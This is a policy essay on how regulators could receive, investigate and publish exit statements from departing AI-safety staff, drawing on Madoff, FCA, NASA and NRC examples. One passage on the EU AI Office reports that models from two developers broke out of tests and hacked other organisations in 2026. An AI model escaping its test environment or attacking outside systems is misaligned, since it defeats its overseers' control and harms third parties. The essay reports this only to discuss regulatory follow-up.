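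If all departing safety staff must file a statement, filing one doesn't single anyone out, which protects the people who do report a concern. The form takes most people a few minutes, so this protection seems worth the burdens, provided that the statements stay confidential.

### What publicity protects against

Going public, unlike reporting confidentially, lets other people see what happens next. OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's shares within a day of the Vox article. Beri and Baker suggest that making one's identity public may deter retaliation because it makes retaliation easier to recognize. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. But famous cases include few people who stayed hidden, so this doesn't show that most whistleblowers would rather be named.

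Publicity can also protect a reputation. Dewally and Peck found that directors who announced their resignations were around eight to ten years younger than those who left quietly, and they suggest that younger directors have more to lose from a damaged reputation. A safety researcher who expects a scandal may want it on record that she objected beforehand.

This protection depends on someone taking notice. Journalists took up Kokotajlo's case because the sum was large and the contract was shocking, and they would probably ignore the fortieth entry on a public register. Press coverage doesn't settle every dispute either. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 received coverage, but as Sayidali and colleagues observe, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. By October, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) was citing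 further firings at OpenAI as evidence that letting AI companies regulate themselves is dangerous.

Publicity also doesn't help the researcher with companies that won't hire her, because journalists can't report on a job offer that was never made. It does make it harder for her former employer to punish her, since lawsuits and cancelled shares are visible. A confidential statement keeps her accusation from the employers she hopes to work for next, but if her old company guesses what she did, it can act against her without anyone noticing.

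A departing employee could get some of the benefits of both routes if the law let her reveal later that she had filed a confidential statement. If her former employer began to punish her, she could produce the statement and ask for help. But if she can prove what she wrote, the employer can also pressure her to do so. For example, a developer could offer a generous severance payment to anyone who showed it a statement reporting no concerns, and anyone who didn't take the money would be suspected of having reported some.

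Secret ballots address the same danger by preventing voters from proving how they voted. A regulator could borrow the idea by giving every leaver an identical receipt that shows the date but nothing about the statement's contents. It would release a certified copy only to a court or an official handling a complaint of retaliation. The law would also have to forbid developers from asking what a leaver wrote, because they could still press her to tell them, even if she couldn't prove her answer.

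## Whether the regulator can act on what it receives

Keeping a statement confidential helps protect the researcher, but whether the statement affects the launch she is worried about depends on the officials who receive it. They have to read it in time, judge whether she is right, get evidence from the developer and, if the evidence supports her, make the developer change its plans.

| Step | What the regulator needs | In the researcher's case |
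|---|---|---|
| Read | Enough staff to open every statement within a day or two | Someone notices that the launch is a week away |
| Judge | People who understand how developers test models | A specialist decides whether it matters that the test stopped after 12 of its 30 tasks |
| Investigate | Legal power to demand records, question staff and use the model | An inspector gets the test logs and tries the prompt |
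| Compel | Legal power to order changes, fine the developer or stop a release | The developer finishes the test before it launches |

A government can improve a regulator's ability to read and judge statements by spending money. Giving it the power to investigate and compel usually takes legislation as well, so a drafter should check that the regulator has those powers before requiring anyone to write to it.

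### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the legal power to demand his records and stop him. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005, but the fraud continued until Madoff confessed in December 2008.

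The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) traces what happened to those warnings. Markopolos had tried to reproduce Madoff's steady returns and concluded that the strategy Madoff described could not produce them. That strategy would have required more stock-index options than the whole market had outstanding. The SEC's Boston office passed his 2001 warning to its New York office, which decided within about a day not to pursue it.

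In October 2005 Markopolos sent a longer version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. Boston officials took it seriously, and this time New York opened an investigation. But the staff lawyer on the case had been at the SEC for less than two years, and the team doubted Markopolos from the start, partly because he was neither an investor with Madoff nor an employee. They spent much of their time on the lesser question of whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser.

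When Madoff testified in May 2006, he gave SEC investigators his account number at the clearing house that keeps records of US share holdings. One call there could have shown that he was not making the trades he claimed. Madoff later told the Inspector General that he had expected the investigators to call and thought it was all over. They never called, and the SEC closed the case in January 2008, after he had registered as an adviser.

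The Inspector General found no evidence that staff had any improper connection with Madoff, according to beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC*. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) quotes the Inspector General as saying that the SEC had "more than ample information". The SEC had read the warnings and had the power to act on them, but it misjudged them and then investigated the wrong thing.

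A departing safety employee would be harder to dismiss than Markopolos, because she worked inside the company. But the regulator may have more trouble checking her claims, because a developer usually keeps its own test logs, whereas an independent clearing house held the records that would have proved Markopolos right. Sometimes a cloud provider or an outside evaluator will have a copy of the logs, so the exit form should include a question about who else holds the evidence. The regulator could then go to them before the developer knew about the inquiry.

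The Boston officials who found Markopolos convincing could not make New York investigate properly. An AI regulator could guard against this by requiring a technical specialist to agree in writing before anyone closes a case.

### What established regulators do with their reports

The FCA publishes the fullest figures. In the year to March 2026 it received 1,375 whistleblowing reports, 22% more than the year before, according to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). It closed 1,252, with these results:

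| What the FCA did | Reports closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restricting a firm's permissions | 59 | 5% |
| Lesser action, such as a visit or a request for information | 464 | 37% |
| Used the report in its wider work but took no direct action on it | 662 | 53% |
| Kept it for reference, because it did not indicate harm | 43 | 3% |
| Other, including duplicates and matters outside its remit | 24 | 2% |

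The share of whistleblowing reports to the FCA that lead to significant action varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 3% in the last quarter of 2025 (*Whistleblowing quarterly data 2025 Q4*) and 9% in the first quarter of 2026 (*Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1*). Priya Dave, a lawyer who used to work at the FCA, said in MoneyAge's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025* that the 3% figure made a fall in reports unsurprising, because the risks to whistleblowers still outweighed the rewards.

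Between April and June 2026, the FCA closed 56 cases with significant action, almost as many as in the whole previous year. Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* reports that the share of closed cases with any direct action barely changed, from 44% a year earlier to 43%. That broader figure is a better guide to whether the FCA follows up reports, though it counts a single request for information as action.

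The SEC's figures are harder to interpret. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips, of which two people sent about 12,000. In the same year the SEC gave awards to 48 people in 31 enforcement actions, or about three awards for every 1,000 tips from everyone else. The SEC may also have acted on tips that earned no award, because it pays awards only where a case brings in penalties of more than $1 million, often years after the tip. The share of tips that led to an investigation would be more useful, but the SEC doesn't report it.

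Award rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tips. Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. Outten & Golden, a law firm with a whistleblower practice, says the agency now has fewer enforcement staff, has merged field offices and has disbanded some units.

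### Why a low share is hard to interpret

A regulator may take little action because the reports are weak. The two people who sent the SEC 12,000 tips in a year can't have had inside evidence for many of them. Weak reports explain the FCA's results less well, since the FCA classed only 5% of closed reports as indicating no harm or as "other".

Limited powers are another possible reason, particularly when a report describes a danger that breaks no rule.

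A regulator may also neglect a warning. A table like the FCA's would have listed Markopolos's 2001 warning as one more report that led to no direct action. The 662 reports that informed the FCA's wider work may include many that helped it spot a pattern, and also a warning that someone should have pursued, but readers can't tell from the table.

An AI regulator could make its figures more useful by publishing why it closed each group of cases: the evidence didn't support the concern, the developer had fixed the problem, the regulator had no power to act, or it didn't have enough staff. A legislature would respond differently to each reason. The legislature should also ask what share of the statements that raise a concern lead to action. Under a universal duty, most statements would raise no concern, so even an excellent regulator would act on few of the total.

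AI regulators have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, which gives them one advantage over the FCA, which oversees the conduct of nearly 35,000 businesses. An official could know each developer's safety policy and launch schedule, and quickly recognise when a statement mattered.

### The EU AI Office

Of the existing bodies that could receive an exit statement, the EU AI Office has the strongest powers over developers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how they escalate:

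1. The Office can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If those aren't enough, or its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

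The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. In the researcher's case, inspectors could ask her managers why they stopped the test.

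The Office has far fewer people than these powers suggest. Just before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the total at 145 staff, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

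The staff's skills matter as much as their number. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (reported in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A cybersecurity specialist may not know whether a model's advice on a laboratory step is dangerous. The Office might turn to its scientific panel for help with such questions. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission.

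The EU AI Office has used its powers promptly but cautiously. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of tests that summer and hacked other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Someone who had worked on those tests could have explained in a statement to the Office what was missing.

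In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January, about half a year after the incidents. Some of the delay may have legal causes, since the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model still in testing. The researcher's concern fits more easily within the Act because her model is about to go on sale. But she has a week, and the Office has not yet shown that it can act that fast.

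### California, Washington and London

Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). That is a small sum for a large developer, which under the statute has annual revenue of more than $500 million. The Attorney General's office was also short of technical expertise when the law passed, though Ganz and Koch reported that it was hiring an AI expert.

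The Institute for Law & AI explains that if a safety employee calls the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, staff should refer the call to the appropriate authority for possible investigation. It is hard to say which authority that would be when the danger breaks no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change anything.

That office mainly handles disasters. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, it had 23 unfinished reports on the lessons of past emergencies, some dating back to 2017. The office told LAist that the number and complexity of these reviews affect how long they take. The backlog is a reason to give a new duty its own staff and deadlines. It doesn't prove that the office would neglect AI, because reviewing a wildfire is very different from reading a two-page statement.

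The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the opposite weakness. Its staff test advanced models, but it began as a partner for developers, relied on voluntary agreements for access, and had no power of its own to stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute is similar, and started with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the Institute in 2025.

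| Recipient | Can it judge a technical claim? | Can it demand evidence? | Can it change what the developer does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Often, with a small team and outside experts | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, up to recalling the model |
| California's Attorney General | Only with more specialists | Yes, if it suspects a violation | By seeking penalties for violations |
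| California's Office of Emergency Services | Unproven | No clear power | No clear power |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes | By agreement | By persuasion |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | By agreement | By persuasion |

Outside the EU, technical skill and legal power mostly belong to different bodies. California could partly fix this without creating a new agency. Its Attorney General can already share employees' reports with the federal government, and could ask the federal centre to check the researcher's prompt before deciding whether the developer had broken the law. The two offices would need to agree on a deadline for such checks in advance, because negotiating one could take longer than the week she has.

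### How much work ten statements a month would create

No AI authority appears to have published how many insider reports it has received. California's first figures are due in 2027. AI CERTs, a certification company, cites 20 whistleblower submissions in 2024 under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which also regulates a small number of large technology companies. A duty to file exit statements would produce more reports than a voluntary channel like that one.

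Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator receives ten statements a month. Reading and checking them takes two staff-days each, or 20 in total. Three of the ten each lead to an inquiry that takes 40 staff-days, which adds 120. The regulator therefore needs 140 staff-days a month, but its five staff each work about 18 days a month after holidays and training, which provides only 90.

If the regulator's staff read every statement first, they have 70 staff days a month left for inquiries, enough to complete 21 in a year. The statements require 36 inquiries, so 15 are still waiting at the end of the year. A new concern added to the end of that queue will wait more than eight months before anyone starts on it.

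Triage, or sorting cases by urgency and strength, can shorten the queue. Suppose six of the ten statements are nil statements, which take half a day each to check. Suppose also that staff start each inquiry with an eight-day check of the most important records, and spend the other 32 days only if that check supports the concern.

| How the regulator works | Staff-days needed each month | Backlog after a year, in staff-days |
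|---|---|---|
| Full reading and full inquiries | 140 | 600 |
| Quick check of nil statements | 131 | 492 |
| The same, with eight-day first checks; two of three inquiries continue | 99 | 108 |
| The same, but one of three inquiries continues | 67 | None |

Faster reading saves little time, because inquiries take up most of it. Ending inquiries early saves far more, but it is also where the regulator is most likely to make a serious mistake. If one in three inquiries continues past the first check, staff will end 24 a year at that point. If they are wrong about one in 12 of those, they will drop two serious cases. The SEC's New York office made this kind of early decision when it took one day to decide not to pursue Markopolos's complaint about Madoff.

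Sorting by launch date carries less risk. The regulator would do the same amount of work but start with the researcher's case instead of a case about a model due in six months.

Opening random inquiries to protect a source would add to the regulator's workload. If it opened them after a quarter of the other seven departures, it would have 1.75 more a month. These would take 70 staff-days as full inquiries or 14 as first checks. The first checks would bring the total in the last row of the table to 81 staff-days, within the 90 available, but they would do little to hide the source of a report that led to a full inquiry.

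A legislature could also hire more people. Eight staff would supply 144 staff-days a month, enough to do all the work without triage, so the backlog in this example comes entirely from being three people short. Finding three more may be harder than paying for them, because the people best able to judge a frontier developer's tests can earn far more by working for one. At the same rate, the EU AI Office's unit of 36 could supply roughly 650 staff-days a month. These statements would take up more than a fifth of that, and the unit would have to fit them around its existing work.

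### Whether publicity can make up for a weak regulator

Supporters of public filing can argue that the regulator's competence matters less if everyone can read the statement. Journalists can investigate, investors can press the board, and legislators can call witnesses. A confidential notice relies on one office, and if that office makes the mistake New York made, nobody else will know there was anything to correct.

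Recent events give this argument some support. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach of another company from a corporate blog post. Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, used the case to urge the AI Office to be more active, and within about three months the Office had questioned OpenAI. It would probably have done so without the publicity, but the publicity gave politicians something to press it about.

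But publicity did not stop Madoff. In May 2001, the trade publication *MAR/Hedge* and the financial weekly *Barron's* questioned his returns. SEC officials knew of the articles, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General, but the fraud lasted another seven years. Journalists could report that the returns looked implausible, but they had no right to see the clearing house's records, and the people who had that right never used it.

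Outsiders would face the same obstacle with AI before a model goes on sale, when they have only the departing researcher's word against the developer's. After that, independent researchers can probe the model and may well find the weakness themselves. Legislators who can subpoena witnesses, as the New York City Council did in October 2026, are an exception, but a hearing takes weeks to arrange and they may need help to understand the answers.

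Publicity can also overwhelm a small regulator with messages. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, rose from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025. The European Ombudsman (2026) attributes this partly to AI tools recommending the office to people who ask for help. The office opened 415 inquiries in 2024 and 492 in 2025, a drop from about 18 to 14 for every 100 complaints.

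If a published exit statement led 2,000 people to write to the five-person regulator, and each message took 15 minutes to read and file, they would take up more than 60 of its 90 staff-days that month. Few of the writers would know anything about the test, but one might be a colleague who saw it, so the regulator couldn't just delete the messages. A separate channel for people with a professional connection to the developer, such as the AI Office's whistleblower tool, would make that colleague easier to find.

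How much publicity helps therefore depends on what is wrong with the regulator. If it has the power to act but is slow or timid, public pressure may push it to act. If it lacks specialists, a newspaper story won't supply them in time for a launch, and if it lacks legal power, only a legislature can provide it. Pressure can also distort a regulator's priorities. If it has 70 staff-days a month for inquiries, spending 40 of them on the statement in the headlines delays every other case by more than two weeks, including any more dangerous ones that haven't made the news.

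## Combining a confidential report with limited publication

If a regulator keeps every exit statement secret, outsiders can't tell whether anyone read them, but departing staff will soon write statements with little in them if it publishes them all. Other fields have tried several arrangements between full secrecy and full publication, and most could be adapted for AI.

### Announcing that a report exists

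Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, began testing this approach in July 2025. About a week after telling a company about a flaw, the team publishes the company's name, the product, the date of the report and the date it plans to publish the details. It leaves out anything that would help an attacker find the flaw.

A similar notice for exit statements might read: "A former employee of this developer filed a statement on 1 March. The regulator will decide what to do by 29 March." Readers would learn nothing about the concern, but they could see whether the regulator met its deadline. The SEC refused to tell Francine McKenna even how many confidential reports auditors had sent it, a number she could have found by counting notices like this.

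The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, posts a narrower notice when one of its own employees formally disputes a decision. Under the NRC's (2023) directive on these disputes, an official lists the subject on an internal website and marks the case as pending. Only people who need the documents can see them until the case closes.

Unlike a software flaw, an exit statement has an author whom the company could punish. If the regulator announces only statements that raise a concern, a developer that recently lost just one safety employee will know who complained. Announcing every statement, including those that raise no concern, avoids this, but readers then learn only that someone left and filed a statement. They can still use the announcements to check that no statements have gone missing.

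### Summaries without names

The California Attorney General's first yearly summary of safety employees' reports is due on 1 January 2027. The Legislature did not specify most of its contents, but the Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary covers only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it need not include unopened reports.

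The summary will also miss warnings from people outside the group that SB 53 protects. Late amendments narrowed that group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The statute requires the summary to be sent to the Legislature and the Governor but doesn't require anyone to publish it. However, the summary's entry in the state's register of agency reports has a space for a link (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

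The first summary is important, even though it will probably be short. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. To be useful, the summary would need to give at least the number of reports received, the number reviewed and what the state did about them. A separate summary of safety incidents from the Office of Emergency Services is due the same day. If incidents rose while employees reported nothing, legislators would have a reason to ask whether employees trusted the hotline.

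Aviation has much longer experience of this. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after a misunderstood clearance from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

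The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then paid for a national reporting system. Because the FAA can punish pilots, it asked NASA to receive the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how the system works:

1. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. A strip on the form holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send a warning without names to whoever can fix it.
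3. An analyst may phone the person to clear up anything confusing.
4. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes other identifying details.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

People evidently trust the system, having sent it more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026. NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts from them, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. The FAA's 2021 circular records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

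An AI regulator could copy the separation between the office that removes names and the office that punishes. It should also have an analyst phone the reporter before removing the name, since the analyst can't ask questions afterwards. Much of the rest would work poorly for AI. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, so a single pilot is hard to identify, but a developer might lose only three safety staff in a year, which would make each of them easier to identify.

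The FAA also promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except those about crimes or accidents, which FAA rules require NASA to pass on with the names attached. A pilot who has made a mistake needs that promise, but a safety researcher who accuses her managers of breaking the law wants her regulator to use her report for enforcement. The regulator must keep her original statement to investigate.

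A summary also doesn't make anyone act. NASA has no authority to correct the hazards it hears about. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport. Several reporting systems had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners, but the FAA had mostly examined them one at a time, asking whether someone had broken a rule. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes an investigator as saying, "The pattern was missed." The official crash report, as quoted by FedScoop, found that the FAA's air traffic arm had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk". An AI regulator could make the same mistake if five people left one team and it treated each departure as a separate case.

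### Publication when the author asks for it

The NRC gives its employees some say over whether their internal dissents are released. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position files a "differing professional opinion" and indicates on the form whether they want managers to consider releasing the case file once the case is closed. They can change their answer later.

An official aims to screen the objection within ten working days. A panel of specialists then examines it, and a senior manager rules on it. The objector can suggest members for the panel. The 2023 directive allowed 135 working days for this whole process and another 77 for an appeal. If the objector has asked for release, the agency aims to decide what to cut within ten more working days. The objector can ask to have their name removed.

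Readers of a published file get the objection, the panel's report and the decision together, after an expert has examined the dispute. Super Micro's investors, by contrast, had to piece together EY's complaint and the company's answer over several months.

But the files have come out slowly. NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion (DPO-2005-003)* (2006) documents a case that an employee filed on 16 February 2005. The panel reported on 19 July, and the file became public on 27 March 2006, more than 13 months after the filing. In another case, the NRC decided the appeal in November 2009, received an e-mail requesting publication the following March, and released the file, *DPO-2008-001* (2010), on 1 June.

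The NRC is now trying to work much faster, with a new target of 11 to 21 working days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff will screen each objection for its importance to safety, and those who handle one will work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials of a companion process, for decisions still in draft, took an average of 7.5 working days. Two trials are little evidence, and staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less, but the target suggests that a regulator could examine a technical dispute within a month.

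The author can say whether they want the file published, but managers decide whether to release any of it, and the manager who ruled on the objection has the final say over which parts. An author who says no isn't guaranteed secrecy either, because anyone can request the file under the Freedom of Information Act.

Leaving the publication decision to the regulator may even help someone leaving an AI developer. If publication depended entirely on her, the company could pay her to refuse it. If she can only request it, and the regulator sometimes says no, the company can't tell from an unpublished statement whether she kept such a deal.

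### A publication timer

Project Zero also normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix, then publishes the details. If not, the team publishes them when the 90 days end.

Lawsuits under the False Claims Act take longer to become public. The insider's complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates, and the accused company doesn't receive a copy. The department can ask the court for more time, and cases often stay sealed for years.

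With a timer, a statement is published after a set period unless the regulator gives a reason to keep it secret, so officials can't keep it secret just by ignoring it. The False Claims Act shows how easily extensions can defeat this, so a drafter should allow only one extension.

The weakness of a publication deadline is that it can pass before anyone has checked the accusation. A software company can test a reported flaw itself in a day or two, but it takes longer to establish whether managers stopped a safety test for a bad reason. A regulator with an eight-month queue and a 60-day deadline would publish most accusations unexamined.

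### Waiting for a second report

Many people would report a problem if they knew that someone else was going to. In the 2012 article *Information Escrows*, legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a trusted third party could hold such reports without showing them to the authorities. In their main example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint, and the third party passes it on only if another person accuses the same harasser. Callisto, a US non-profit, used this idea to build a matching system for survivors of sexual assault.

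An escrow works best where one person harms many others. A frontier developer's safety team is small, and perhaps only two or three people who leave it will know about a particular test. The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which someone who leaves a developer with a hidden failure has a 15% chance of objecting in public and a 40% chance of objecting if they can write freely. Its other assumptions are that the chance of objecting through the escrow is also 40%, that the escrow needs two matching reports, and that people decide independently.

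| Leavers who know about the failure | Chance that a public filing reveals it | Chance that an escrow passes it on | Chance that a confidential notice reaches the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 39% | 35% | 78% |
| 4 | 48% | 52% | 87% |
| 5 | 56% | 66% | 92% |

The escrow does better than public filing only when four people know, and it does worse than the confidential notice in every row. To do better than the notice, an escrow would have to make people far more willing to write than the notice does. Even then, the first report might sit unread while the developer launched the model.

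Matching is more useful for deciding what to publish. The regulator could read every statement on arrival and treat a second, independent account of a claim as a reason to publish it. NASA's analysts do something similar when they combine several reports of one event into a single record. Two matching accounts aren't proof, though, because both people may be repeating what a third person told them.

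### One way to put the pieces together

The procedure below is an illustration and not a law. Its deadlines are suggestions, counted in working days.

The form has two parts. In the public part, the leaver writes a claim of at most 100 words that they would accept having published. The confidential part holds the evidence, the names and any dangerous information. The leaver also says whether they want the public part released, or can decide later.

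| Step | Who acts | Ordinary case | Launch a week away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The leaver sends both parts | Day 0 | Monday |
| Acknowledgement | The regulator sends every leaver an identical receipt | Day 1 | Monday |
| First decision | The regulator says whether it is taking up the concern, and cuts anything dangerous from the public part | Day 5 | Wednesday |
| Company's reply | The developer answers the public part and supplies records | Day 15 | Thursday |
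| Regulator's decision | The regulator chooses to release, refuse or extend once | Day 20 | Friday |
| Release or refusal | The regulator publishes the claim with the company's reply, or gives the leaver its reasons for refusing | Day 21 | Friday |
| Appeal | The leaver or the developer goes to an independent reviewer | By day 31 | By the next Wednesday |
| Result of appeal | The reviewer decides | By day 41 | By the next Friday |

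A nil statement stops at the first decision and is included in a yearly count. A statement also stays off the public track if its author doesn't want it published. The regulator can still investigate the statement, but it asks the developer for a wide range of records and doesn't show the developer the claim.

When the regulator publishes a claim, it adds a sentence stating whether the records support the claim, contradict it or do not settle it. It may refuse to publish if even the short version would be dangerous or would expose a colleague, or if it makes an accusation that the records clearly disprove. Once a year it publishes the number of refusals for each reason.

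The regulator has a deadline, which an extension pushes back by 20 days. If it misses the deadline, it must release the public part of the report the next day, along with the company's reply and a warning that nobody has checked the claim. This applies only if the departing employee asked for publication and the regulator has already removed anything dangerous. In urgent cases, an unchecked claim could do more damage because it might stop a launch needlessly, so the regulator would take no part in publishing it. The departing employee would instead gain the right to publish it herself.

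Developers shouldn't be able to use appeals to delay publication. A developer could challenge particular words, which would stay hidden until a reviewer decided, but the rest would be published on time. The reviewer should come from outside the regulator, unlike at the NRC, where appeals go to the agency's own leaders.

The leaver also needs protection that continues after publication. Gitau and colleagues propose that US courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. Here the 90 days should start again on publication, because the developer may have had no reason to punish anyone before then.

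### Three people leave

Suppose three people resign from the same developer, and consider what each would write under a public-only rule, a confidential-only rule and the combined procedure. Ines is moving to a university and has no safety concerns. Marcus says the company told a regulator that its model had completed 2 of 50 hacking tasks, but that the logs he worked on show 11. Leila believes that every frontier developer is moving too fast, but does not know of any broken rules. Marcus and Leila both want to speak publicly.

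| Leaver and route | What the regulator learns | What the developer learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, public only | She has no concerns, on day 0 | The same, on day 0 | The same, on day 0 |
| Ines, confidential only | She has no concerns, on day 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ines, combined | She has no concerns, on day 0 | Nothing | One more nil statement in the yearly count |
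| Marcus, public only | A cautious claim without the figures, on day 0 | The same, on day 0 | The same, on day 0 |
| Marcus, confidential only | Both figures and where the logs are, on day 0 | That the regulator wants its test records, in the first week | Nothing, unless the regulator brings a case |
| Marcus, combined | Both figures and where the logs are, on day 0 | That the regulator wants its test records, then his claim, by day 6 | His claim, the company's reply and what the records show, on day 21 |
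| Leila, public only | Her argument, on day 0 | The same, on day 0 | The same, on day 0 |
| Leila, confidential only | Her argument, on day 0 | Nothing | Nothing, unless she also posts it |
| Leila, combined | Her argument, on day 0 | The same, on day 6 | The same, on day 6 |

Marcus gains the most from the combined procedure. Under the public-only rule, his former employer would read his accusation at the same time as the regulator and could tamper with the logs. The combined procedure lets the regulator demand records of all the year's hacking tests before it shows the company his claim. If he is right, the company may have broken the law. SB 53, for example, forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

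He may also be wrong. Perhaps the company left out nine successes because the model had found the answers online, and explained this in an appendix he never saw. His accusation could circulate for weeks under the public-only rule before anyone found that explanation. Under the combined procedure, the regulator would either publish the explanation beside his claim or refuse to publish the claim.

Ines gains almost nothing from the extra steps. Her nil statement is slightly useful to the regulator whichever route she uses, and on a public register the company could quote it in its marketing.

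Leila is worse off in one respect, because the regulator takes five days to check a text that she could have posted herself on the first day. She accuses nobody of a breach, so the regulator has nothing to investigate and skips the company's reply. The procedure shouldn't stop her from posting the text herself. If she also files it with the regulator, readers can at least confirm her job and dates of employment.

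### Objections to combining

Publishing a notice that a statement was filed, without its text, invites rumour, as the US government's unexplained reference to cryptographic discoveries did in December 2026. A notice that someone had left a biological-weapons team and filed a statement could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The regulator can reduce this risk by publishing the notices for all leavers together every three months, without naming their teams. These notices would contain little information, but they only have to show that the regulator isn't losing statements.

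Releasing unchecked accusations is a more serious problem. The warning label will help careful readers, but a headline writer may leave it out. Printing the developer's reply beside the claim probably offers better protection. A legislature that still finds this unfair to the developer could limit the automatic release to the fact that the regulator missed its deadline. The departing employee would then have to decide whether to publish the claim under her own name, which would be harder on her.

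Summaries of a few cases can identify people even if their names are left out. If a summary in January lists six concerns in total and the next one lists seven, a developer that lost one safety employee in between can guess who raised the seventh. A common remedy is to merge or hide any category with fewer than five reports. In a year with four concerns, the public would then learn only that there were fewer than five. The regulator could say more about its own work, such as how many tests it had made developers repeat, without describing what anyone had reported.

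Complexity also makes leavers less candid. A leaver who doesn't understand the rules will write the whole statement as if her former employer were going to read it, so the confidential part will be no more candid than a public filing. Even auditors struggle with simpler forms, as the statements that Companies House rejected show.

The regulator should therefore handle most of the complexity. The leaver would see two boxes, one question about publication, and a plainly worded promise that nobody will publish what she writes in the second box without her consent. That promise has to be in the statute, because officials who made it informally might not be able to keep it.

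The regulator also needs enough staff to prepare statements for release. In the earlier example of a five-person regulator, basic work and a modest number of random inquiries took 81 of the 90 staff-days available each month. If four statements a month raised concerns, and each took three staff-days to prepare for release, the total would rise to 93.

### When one route is enough

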